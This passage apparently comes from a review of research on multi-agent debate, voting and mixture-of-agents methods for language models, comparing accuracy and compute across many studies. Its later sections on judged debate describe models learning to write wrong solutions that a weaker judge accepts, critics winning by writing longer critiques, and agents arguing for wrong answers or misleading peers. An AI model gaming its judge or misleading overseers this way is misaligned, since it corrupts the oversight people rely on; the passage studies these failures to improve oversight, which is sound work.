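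The exchange improved some individual agents. After debate on GSM-Hard, the average Qwen agent was right 56.1% of the time, compared with 54.0% after self-correction. But voting added only 2.7 points to the debaters' accuracy, compared with 7.0 points for the agents that had worked alone. Llama showed the same pattern on both sets of questions. This fits the urn account, in which an exchange reduces the gain from voting. Ministral failed differently on GSM-Hard, where agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time.

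The smaller gaps are less certain than they appear from the reported statistics. Except for Qwen on GSM-Hard, each row is based on 100 questions that the teams answered three times, but the analysis treats these as 300 separate questions. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 63%, 65% and 54% with debate in the three runs and 68%, 64% and 68% with self-correction, so debate was ahead only in the second run.

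A vote is also hard to beat with a more structured division of work. In the fact-checking experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, one small model judged 186 of 300 claims correctly, and a vote over five of its verdicts on each claim got 196 right. A procedure with proposers and an auditor got only 153 to 164 right alone, because it abstained on almost half the claims. Using the single model's verdict wherever the procedure abstained raised the total to 195, with a similar amount of compute to the vote.

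### Predicting when debate will help

Even if debate doesn't help on average, a user could still benefit from using it only on questions where it is likely to help. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) looked for a way to identify these questions with little compute. Using 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Ministral, they compared a direct answer, a vote over three samples and a two-agent debate with a moderator, each limited to 960 generated tokens.

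On 300 multi-hop questions, debate beat the vote by 3.4 points with Llama and lost by 2.0 with Ministral. On 150 school mathematics problems, debate lost by 22.6 points with Llama and won by 4.6 with Ministral, though a direct answer from Ministral beat both methods by more than 11 points. As in Tran and Kiela's experiment, the methods had equal token limits but did not use equal numbers of tokens. On the multi-hop questions, where debate won with Llama, the model typically wrote 518 tokens for a debate, about twenty times the 26 it wrote for a vote.

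Choosing the best of the three methods for each multi-hop question after seeing the scores would have raised Llama's score from 43.7% to 57.7%, and Ministral's by almost as much. Some of this apparent gain is luck, as with any choice made in hindsight.

An obvious signal is disagreement among the three samples. The results for Llama show how well it works:

| Three samples | Vote right | Debate then got it wrong | Vote wrong | Debate then got it right |
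|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 66 | 18 (27%) | 61 | 17 (28%) |
| Two agree | 43 | 17 (40%) | 56 | 14 (25%) |
| All differ | 12 | 2 (17%) | 62 | 16 (26%) |

Debate corrected about a quarter of the wrong votes regardless of how much the samples agreed, so disagreement doesn't help predict which wrong answers debate can fix. Of the 47 questions where debate corrected the vote, 31 had a majority for a wrong answer, and on 17 of those all three samples agreed. Debate is safer when the samples disagree, mainly because a vote among three different answers is rarely right, which leaves few correct answers for debate to overturn.

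Holding a debate only when all three samples differed beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but both gains could easily be due to chance. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi also asked Llama to give one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, and then to keep or change it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. The wording of the request may have caused this, but either way a user can't rely on this check to decide when to hold a debate.

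### A result in favour of debate

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They tested it on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and measured budget by estimated running time. Besides voting and debate, they tested Mixture-of-Agents, here with copies of one model arranged in layers. After the first layer, each copy reads all the previous layer's answers before writing its own. The last layer is a single copy that merges the answers from the layer before it.

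A single answer scored 64.3%. The best vote used ten samples and scored 68.7%, and using twenty did not help. The best debate, with four agents and two rounds, scored 70.0%. The best layered set-up, with five copies and four layers, scored 71.4% but used about twenty times the budget of a single answer. For budgets up to three times that of a single answer, Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting.

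Debate beat voting by 13 questions in 1,000, or 1.3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. A paired comparison could have been more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. The paper also compares the best of about a dozen forms of debate, the best of fifteen forms of layered aggregation and the best of only three sizes of vote. The best of twelve noisy scores will tend to beat the best of three even if the methods are equally good. The layered method's lead of 2.7 points is harder to explain this way, and layered set-ups did consistently well across neighbouring settings.

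Most of that lead may not require the agents to debate. A two-layer set-up, in which three copies answer independently and a synthesiser merges their answers, scored 70.1%, about the same as the best debate. No agent in it revises its answer after reading another's. On these questions, a model that read three answers did better than a vote over ten. This is encouraging for free-text tasks, which need a synthesiser anyway, but here the synthesiser only had to choose one of the listed options.

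### Why the studies disagree

The best-tested explanations for debate's deficits are faults in the experimental set-up. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited answers to 350 tokens, 82% of Ministral's final debate answers on MMLU-Hard were cut off before stating a choice, and debate trailed self-correction by 26 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it trailed by three points. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found that debate's 1.8-point deficit against voting disappeared once they stopped transcripts from overflowing the model's context window. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, Qwen's self-correction score on MMLU-Hard fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, slightly below debate's 61.7%.

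The choice of budget measure changes how much computation debate appears to use, but it can't explain why Wunderlich and colleagues found a gain where Huang and colleagues found a loss. By the formulas Wunderlich and colleagues use, writing a token takes about twelve times as long as reading one, because a computer can read many tokens at once but must write them one by one. The three-agent debate in the earlier example used as many tokens as fifteen single answers, but would take only as long as about seven. Measuring time therefore favors debate more than counting tokens does. Huang and colleagues counted only answers, which ignores reading entirely and favors debate even more, but they still found that debate did worse.

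Saturation is a more plausible cause. GPT-3.5's vote was still improving between six and nine samples, so each answer used for revision instead of voting gave up some accuracy. Llama 70B's vote had stopped improving by ten samples, and beyond that point only a method that changes or combines answers could improve the result. Wunderlich and colleagues observed the levelling off directly, but nobody has tested whether it explains the difference between the studies. That would require running both sets of questions on the same model.

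Wunderlich and colleagues also found that extra computation helps most on difficult questions. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points on questions the model rarely solved alone, and by 2.2 on those it usually solved. But these figures average over all their methods, including voting, so we can't tell from them whether debate has an advantage on difficult questions. Debate still lost when Bertalanič and Fortuna deliberately chose difficult questions.

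The evidence on whether stronger models gain more from debate is mixed. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters still scored lower in debate than in self-correction on GSM-Hard (58.6% against 63.0%). With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason at length, debate scored 90% on MMLU-Hard, against 87% for self-correction and 86% for a vote over the first answers, but it was again slightly behind on GSM-Hard. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, their strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored three to five points higher in debate than in a single pass on one of the two question sets at every cap from 500 tokens up. However, Google's setting for that model is a guide rather than a strict limit, so the debate may have exceeded the cap. These results suggest that stronger models may gain more from debate, but the Qwen reasoning test had only 100 questions per set, and the Gemini experiment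 did not compare debate with a vote.

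## Experiments with mixed models

Agents that run on different models may gain more from debate than copies of one model can, because their knowledge and mistakes may differ. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 81.5% of debate studies ran same-model debates and only 27.8% ran mixed-model ones (some ran both).

A mixed-model debate may do well because of the models chosen or because they discuss their answers. Comparing it with a vote over independent answers from the same models helps separate these effects, since the vote involves no discussion.

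### The case for mixing

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early case for combining different models, in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. They argued that a model tends to write a better answer after reading other models' answers, even when those are worse than its own. They used six different open models (ones anyone can download) in the layered set-up that Wunderlich and colleagues later tested with copies of one model. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 realistic instructions. An AI judge compares each response with one from GPT-4, and a system's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins, adjusted so that longer responses don't gain from their length. The three-layer mixture scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, the best single model on the benchmark at the time.

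That result compares about a dozen answers with one. Wang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which the same synthesiser merged either one answer from each of the six models or six answers from a single model. The six models scored 61.3% and the single model 56.7%. But the result depends on which model supplies the repeated answers. The single model was apparently Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, because it also scored 56.7% in another of their tests. In that test, answers from WizardLM scored 63.8% with the same synthesiser, more than the six-model mixture.

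Zhang and colleagues ran five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, which gives 36 settings. No method beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of them. Debate usually beat a model that received only the problem. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with only the problem, 74.7% in Du and colleagues' form of debate and 80.7% with the instruction to think step by step. Part of debate's deficit therefore comes from its instructions, and adding the step-by-step instruction improved debate. *PACE*, an audit of nine studies by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), found debate ahead of sample-and-vote in only 19% of the comparisons taken from Zhang and colleagues' results.

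Zhang and colleagues then mixed two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, in four of the debate methods. Each time an agent wrote something, the program picked one of the two at random, so an agent could change models in the middle of a debate. Du and colleagues' method did best:

| Method | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Same-model debate, average of the two models | 72.1 |
| One step-by-step answer, average of the two models | 72.5 |
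| Same-model debate, GPT-4o-mini | 74.3 |
| Mixed-model debate | 76.7 |
| One step-by-step answer, GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 |

The paper reports that mixed debate scored 6.4% higher than the average same-model debate and 5.8% higher than the average step-by-step answer. These are relative gains, equal to 4.6 and 4.2 points, and both baselines average a strong model with a weak one. GPT-4o-mini alone, with one step-by-step answer, scored slightly higher than the mixed debate. On the seven benchmarks where answers can be put to a vote, a vote among GPT-4o-mini's own answers averaged 80.4 and the mixed debate averaged 80.0.

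Mixed debate still beat the better of the two same-model debates in three of the four methods, by 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 points, and lost by 1.7 points in the fourth. This is a respectable result given that Llama wrote about half the text and averaged only about 68 when it answered alone. But these results give a user who knows which model is better no reason to run the debate.

### Quality against diversity

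Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the AlpacaEval test but took all six answers from WizardLM. This method, Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, while a two-layer mixture of all six models scored 59.1%. On its own, WizardLM scored 53.1% and the other five models scored between 25.4% and 43.9%, so five of the six answers in the mixture came from weaker models.

Self-MoA's lead doesn't quite show that one model is enough, because a second model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, merged WizardLM's answers. When Li, Lin and colleagues used the same model to write and merge the answers, the gains over a single answer were smaller. Two models that led the benchmark rose from 76.7% to 78.5% and from 72.4% to 75.0%.

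The researchers explain their results as a trade-off. Adding different models makes the answers more diverse, which helps the synthesiser, but it usually brings in weaker models, which hurts. To measure both effects, they built about seventy sets of six answers for each of three benchmarks, using three models and several temperatures. They defined quality as the average accuracy of the models that supplied the answers. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. They then fitted the equation

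score = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

where quality and diversity are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the sets typically differ from one another.

| Benchmark | Gain from one unit of quality (α) | Gain from one unit of diversity (β) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| CRUX (predicting what short programs do) | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.7 points | 2.8 points |

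Quality and diversity both improve a mixture's score, but quality helps more. On CRUX, a mixture that loses one unit of quality needs more than three extra units of diversity to keep the same score. The equation relating quality and diversity to scores accounts for roughly 70% of the variation in scores. The exact ratios depend on the three models used, so they may not hold for other sets of models.

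Mixing should therefore work best when the models are about equally good but know different things. One test used questions from all three benchmarks, and each model was the best at one benchmark. The best mixture scored 60.0%, and repeated answers from the best all-round model scored 59.7%. Using the right specialist for each benchmark, with the same synthesiser, scored 62.7%, but this requires knowing in advance which specialist to use.

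Mixing models does not guarantee a gain, even when they are equally able. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B both score about 66% on MMLU when they work alone. When Qwen synthesised six answers, accuracy was 69.0% with all six from Qwen, 70.7% with three from each model, and 71.3% with all six from Llama. Another test first merged thirty Qwen answers and then brought in a second model. Llama raised accuracy by about 2%, while a model about 5% weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5%.

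### Mixed debates and the best same-model debate

In most of these tests, models answer independently and a synthesiser merges the results, so the tests provide evidence about the choice of models but little about the effect of debate between them. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared mixed-model and same-model debates among three agents, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested ordinary peer debate, the angel-and-devil method, and a method that makes each agent reason in a different way, for example by writing a program. They used three text benchmarks and three that include images for each method.

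| Method and material | Worst same-model team | Mixed team | Best same-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer debate, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Angel and devil, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Different reasoning, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Peer debate, images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Angel and devil, images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Different reasoning, images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

The mixed team beat the best same-model team once and tied with it once. It was always much closer to the best team than to the worst, so mixing helps protect someone who doesn't know which model to trust from choosing a bad one. Some of that protection is against one very weak model, LLaVA-Next, which averaged 19% on the image benchmarks when it answered alone.

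*M3MAD-Bench* compares debate with voting only for copies of one model, not for the mixed roster. On the text benchmarks, peer debate beat the vote by 0.5 to 1.3 points with four of five models and lost by 0.2 points with the fifth. This is better for debate than most other results with copies of one model, although debate generated six answers and the vote used five. The researchers also read 100 failed debates. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, and in 17 a correct answer came up but the final step failed to select it.

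*Mixture-of-Models* (2026) is more favourable to mixing. It compares a mixed team with the team's best single model, using the same multi-round procedure for both, and attributes the improvement to the different models rather than the extra computation. Because both sides used the same procedure, the comparison supports mixing models but does not show whether the exchange was necessary.

### Debate against a vote over the same roster

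Ferreira and colleagues tested the effect of debate separately from the effect of combining different models. Their study covers 23 open models from eleven developers, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. From 19 of these they formed 80 teams of three different models. In each debate, the three agents answered, revised twice after reading one another's answers, and then voted, producing nine answers in total. The control drew three independent answers from each of the same three models and took a vote over all nine. They ran both methods on the same 100 problems in each of four tasks: arithmetic, school mathematics, academic knowledge and common sense.

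Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Before rounding, the vote led by 1.04 points, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.61 (the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well). Debate scored higher in only 83 of the 320 combinations of team and task, and the median difference was zero. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of teams but not in the choice of problems, which all the teams shared. Debate also lost on a second set of problems, by 0.93 points, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of problems. Giving more weight to the votes of more accurate models increased the vote's lead to 1.35 points.

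The loss depended on how good the models were:

| Team members | Debate | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7% | 93.2% | +0.4 |
| Three middling | 87.0% | 88.2% | −1.2 |
| Two middling, one weak | 84.9% | 87.1% | −2.2 |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8% | 83.7% | −2.9 |
| Three weak | 75.6% | 76.7% | −1.1 |

Teams of three strong models did slightly better when they debated, and the interval for their gain excludes zero. There were only eight such teams, and "strong" means scoring at least 85% on fairly easy benchmarks. Still, the overall loss from debate may not apply to more capable models.

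The gap between debate and voting also closed with larger teams. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate in five-agent teams, made up of four models with either the strongest or the weakest used twice, against votes over fifteen answers. Debate was ahead by 0.04 points when the strongest model was used twice and by 0.56 points when the weakest was, but both intervals include zero. Teams with two copies of the weakest model beat the vote on academic knowledge by 2.8 points. However, this is one of twenty comparisons, each for one type of team on one task, and about one in twenty 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance if there were no real difference.

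The exchange did correct errors. In ten of the three-model teams, one exchange raised the score of a three-answer vote from 84.6% to 87.2%, and further rounds added almost nothing. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities in the first round, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams, which supports the idea that different models are better at catching one another's mistakes. But each round of revision uses three more answers, and on average, using them for more independent attempts worked slightly better. Independent attempts also used fewer tokens. In the same-model debates, rereading the other agents' answers raised the total number of tokens to 3.4 times that of the vote, so with the same number of tokens the vote could have used about thirty answers instead of nine.

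Mixed teams of weaker models often beat their best member by a wide margin. On academic knowledge and common sense, debates among weak and middling models beat the best member's single answer by at least ten points in 19 combinations of team and task. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points, compared with 16.4 for a vote among the same models. Voting also gained at least ten points in 22 cases where debate did not, while debate did so in four cases where voting did not. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise pooling votes from several small models instead of having them debate.

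The advice to skip the debate is better supported than the advice to mix models, because the best model in the group gave only one answer while the mixed group gave nine. Voting over repeated answers from a single model can produce gains of the same size. LFM2.5-8B, for example, scored 61% on academic knowledge with one answer and 79% with a vote over nine of its own answers.

### Assigned personas and overflowing transcripts

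A simpler way to make agents differ is to give copies of one model different personas. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 extreme personas, including a Roman jurist devoted to precedent and a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and chose the most diverse combination for each model. Debate with personas averaged 81.9% across the four tasks, compared with 84.4% for ordinary debate and 80.4% for a single answer.

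To test whether the drop came from agents being too different to understand one another, the researchers also gave them three nearly identical personas. Accuracy fell even further, to 4.3 points below ordinary debate on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic knowledge and 7.3 on common sense. As the personas became more different, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly, so the harm came from playing a character at all. These characters had nothing to do with the tasks, so the result doesn't rule out useful roles, such as an agent that checks legal claims. More capable models lost less. With Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the study, debate with personas beat a vote over nine answers by four points on academic knowledge and two on common sense.

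The false deficit in Ferreira and colleagues' same-model debates, mentioned earlier, came from transcript overflow in five models that write long reasoning. As the transcript grew, these models ran out of space and returned empty final answers, which were marked wrong. In seven-agent debates on three of the tasks, one of them left at least 93% of its final answers empty. After the researchers raised the limit on what a model can process at once to about 131,000 tokens and repeated the affected runs, same-model debate trailed the vote by only 0.06 points. The mixed teams' loss of 1.04 points is a separate result, and the researchers state that their headline numbers use the corrected runs.

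A similar fault gave debate an advantage on a set of graduate-level science questions. The software limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens per answer, which cut off many independent attempts before they reached an answer. Debaters could finish sooner by building on the other agents' answers. Debate beat the vote by 3.2 points under this limit, but trailed it by 0.6 points under the intended limit of 40,960 tokens.

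### When a different model joins

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from mixing models. The researchers mainly studied agents that try to mislead the others, but they also tested panels of only honest agents. In those panels, they replaced one of three identical agents with a different model, ran a five-round debate, and measured the final accuracy of the two agents still using the original model.

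| Original model | Newcomer | Task | Same-model panel | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120b | Competition mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b | Competition mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | School mathematics | 40.1% | 43.7% |

Most of the improvement came in the first exchange, when the Llama 70B agents rose from 43.8% to 69.8%. They changed a wrong answer to the right one in 27.3% of cases, compared with 1.3% when they debated only copies of themselves. Changes that ended in a wrong answer increased only slightly, from 11.0% to 14.8%.

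These are the clearest examples of correct answers passing from one model to another in an exchange. But the same pattern would appear if the Llama agents simply copied a more accurate newcomer. Nilayam and colleagues do not compare the panels with gpt-oss-120b working alone or with a vote. If gpt-oss-120b gets more than 71% of these problems right by itself, a user would do better to ask it directly.

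Debate could in principle beat a vote on a panel with two Llama agents and one newcomer, because a newcomer with the right answer can lead the Llama agents to change theirs instead of being outvoted. Ferreira and colleagues tested similar teams, with two agents from the weaker of two models and one from the stronger. Debate still scored 1.6 points lower than the vote over nine answers, although the interval runs from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 1.0.

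### Free text

The results for writing are more favourable to combining models without a vote. Wang and colleagues found that a model did clearly better when it wrote a new text from six answers than when it picked one of the six. On a test that scores twelve skills, their mixture of models produced more complete and insightful, though slightly wordier, answers than the same model did alone.

In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), five models from different developers, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, either debated or voted on pieces of creative writing. Debate scored higher for quality, at 85.6 versus 79.2 in one comparison and 84.1 versus 78.8 in another. The results of separate debates were slightly more alike than those of separate votes. The quality gain is the strongest result in favor of exchange among mixed models, because the same models debated and voted. However,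 debaters can also improve a text by revising it, while voters can only choose an existing one, so without a self-correction control like Bertalanič and Fortuna's, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the exchange.

Ferreira and colleagues had copies of one model write biographies of 40 computer scientists, and AI judges checked each claim against a reference article. Among the claims the judges could verify, 54.6% were right in a single biography, 55.6% after a debate and 64.6% in nine independent biographies. The last figure pools claims from nine separate texts, so it doesn't describe any one biography a reader would receive. The comparison between debate and a single biography is more useful, and the small difference suggests that debate did little for factual accuracy.

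### Leading models

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. No published test seems to compare, at equal budget, a debate among leading models from different companies with a vote over the same models' answers. In the closest experiment, the models did not communicate. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, pooled forecasts from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model they had trained to forecast. Although newer models have since overtaken them, these models are far more capable than most of those in the debate experiments.

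For forecasts, the trade-off between quality and diversity is an exact formula. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that different models give to an event, let p̄ be their average, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of an average forecast equals the models' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two models give probabilities of 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Their disagreement is 0.0225, so the pooled forecast of 75% has an error of 0.0625. That is better than the models' average error but worse than the second model's error. Pooling therefore beats the best model only if the disagreement is larger than the gap between the average error and the best model's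 error.

Aitchison and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025, such as whether a particular politician would announce a candidacy by a given date. They scored forecasts on a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. They searched for the best way to divide five forecasts among the five models. The best combination was two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, even though it ranked third by itself, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

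The paper concludes that drawing every forecast from the strongest model is a mistake, but this search could not test that because it allowed no model more than three of the five forecasts. In a separate test that did allow a single model, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, and including the specially trained model gained about 2.7. But each model contributed the average of three forecasts, so a mixture of three models used nine forecasts and a single model used only three. The researchers also chose the best mixtures using the same 113 questions that they scored them on, which inflates the gains. Still, the small gain from mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro suggests that two top models from rival companies may add little to each other.

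## Experiments in which a judge reads the debate

A judged debate can succeed even if the debaters never change their minds, because only the judge's verdict has to be right.

### Two measures of success

The judge's accuracy and the debaters' accuracy can differ widely. If experimenters assign two debaters opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy is 50% whatever they know, while the judge's can be much higher. A judge can also be right when no debater is, by rejecting the only answer offered, but the user is still left without a correct answer.

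*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where debate helped the judge but not the user. The experiment used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them right. The model pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Two weaker models served as judges.

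| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| The judge reads a debate | 49.2% |
| The judge reads two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| The judge reads a discussion in which the models may change sides | 62.1% |
| Always take the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 30 points. But tossing a coin between the two answers would have scored 50%, and a user who knew which model was stronger would have been right more often by trusting it. The discussion came closer to that result because the two models nearly always agreed in the end, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. This is effectively a peer debate with a judge added, so mistakes the models agree on usually get past the judge.

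### When the judge cannot see the evidence

The best-known success for judged debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used two-option questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds, using the most persuasive of 16 drafts each time. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

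The main comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a position similar to the judge's. In the experiment, however, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
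|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | – |

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Debate also beat the unaided judge by 28 points, whether the judge was a model or a person, but the debaters' quotations gave the judge evidence the unaided judge never saw. When Khan and colleagues removed the arguments and left only the quotations, model judges scored higher than they did with the full debate, so the quotations seem to have helped more than the arguments.

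More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Debaters also won more often when they argued for the true answer. This supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the debater can quote the text to do so.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. On three reading tasks, only the debaters saw the article. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

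Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task. On the reading tasks, every judge except the weakest also did better with debate than when answering directly without the article, but all the judges did best when they read the article themselves. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge, and the judge that was the same model as the debaters, did better without debate. On the image task there was no clear difference.

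Kenton and colleagues also separately examined cases where a model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the five text tasks, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always accepted it would score 84% without catching any mistakes. Judges caught wrong answers much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they also rejected more right ones. Because right answers were far more common, overall accuracy was no higher with debate and often lower. Debate is therefore more useful for catching a model's mistakes than for getting the most right answers.

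### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, says whether it thinks the solution is right, and the two then argue for their positions. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The experiment hides nothing from the judge and doesn't force either copy to defend a side. In the consultancy arm, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks are 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

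They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For each label, "correct" and "incorrect", one calculates

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the times the judge used the label rightly, FP the times it used the label wrongly, and FN the times it should have used the label but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 74%. Its F1 is 85% for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 43%.

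| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. Debate helped only when the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, judges in the successful pairings worked through the problem themselves at least 91% of the time during debates. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate, where it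 tended to summarise what the critic had said. Both unsuccessful pairings lacked both a critic with an advantage over the judge and a judge that usually worked through the problem itself in debate, so these five pairings can't establish which matters more.

Where debate helped, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so copying the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. That is fine if the critic is honest, but the experiment doesn't show whether the judge could resist a critic that tried to mislead it.

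Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. With the larger Qwen models, the judge scored 66.1% with only the solution, 69.2% after a consultancy, 84.6% after the critic's opening statement and 83.3% after a full debate. Across the three successful pairings, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues in their 2024 study, had also found that extra rounds didn't help model judges. A single critique therefore gives about the same benefit as a full debate with less computation. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because adding a second consultant, who defended a separate solution, made no clear difference with the larger Qwen models and lowered the score with the smaller ones.

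Debate's gain over consultancy depends heavily on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues used Qwen3.5-122B as the judge as well, the consultancy score rose from 69.2% to 80.5% while the debate score barely changed, so the gain shrank from 14 points to 3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the gain to 7.3 points, again by raising the consultancy score. Using a better judge may therefore provide most of the benefit without a critic.

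### Training a model on the verdicts

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a training method, its original role, on mathematics problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to win the approval of a weaker judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%.

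This is encouraging for questions without an answer key, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training. But critics had to keep their critiques to 150 words at most. Without a word limit, they learned to win almost every debate by writing longer critiques, which the judge found more convincing.

### People as judges

Most of these judges were models used in place of people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%.

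The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by about nine points, which could be chance with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other. The evidence that debate helped people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped more than consultancy did.

The effect of debate on accuracy varied among model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance.

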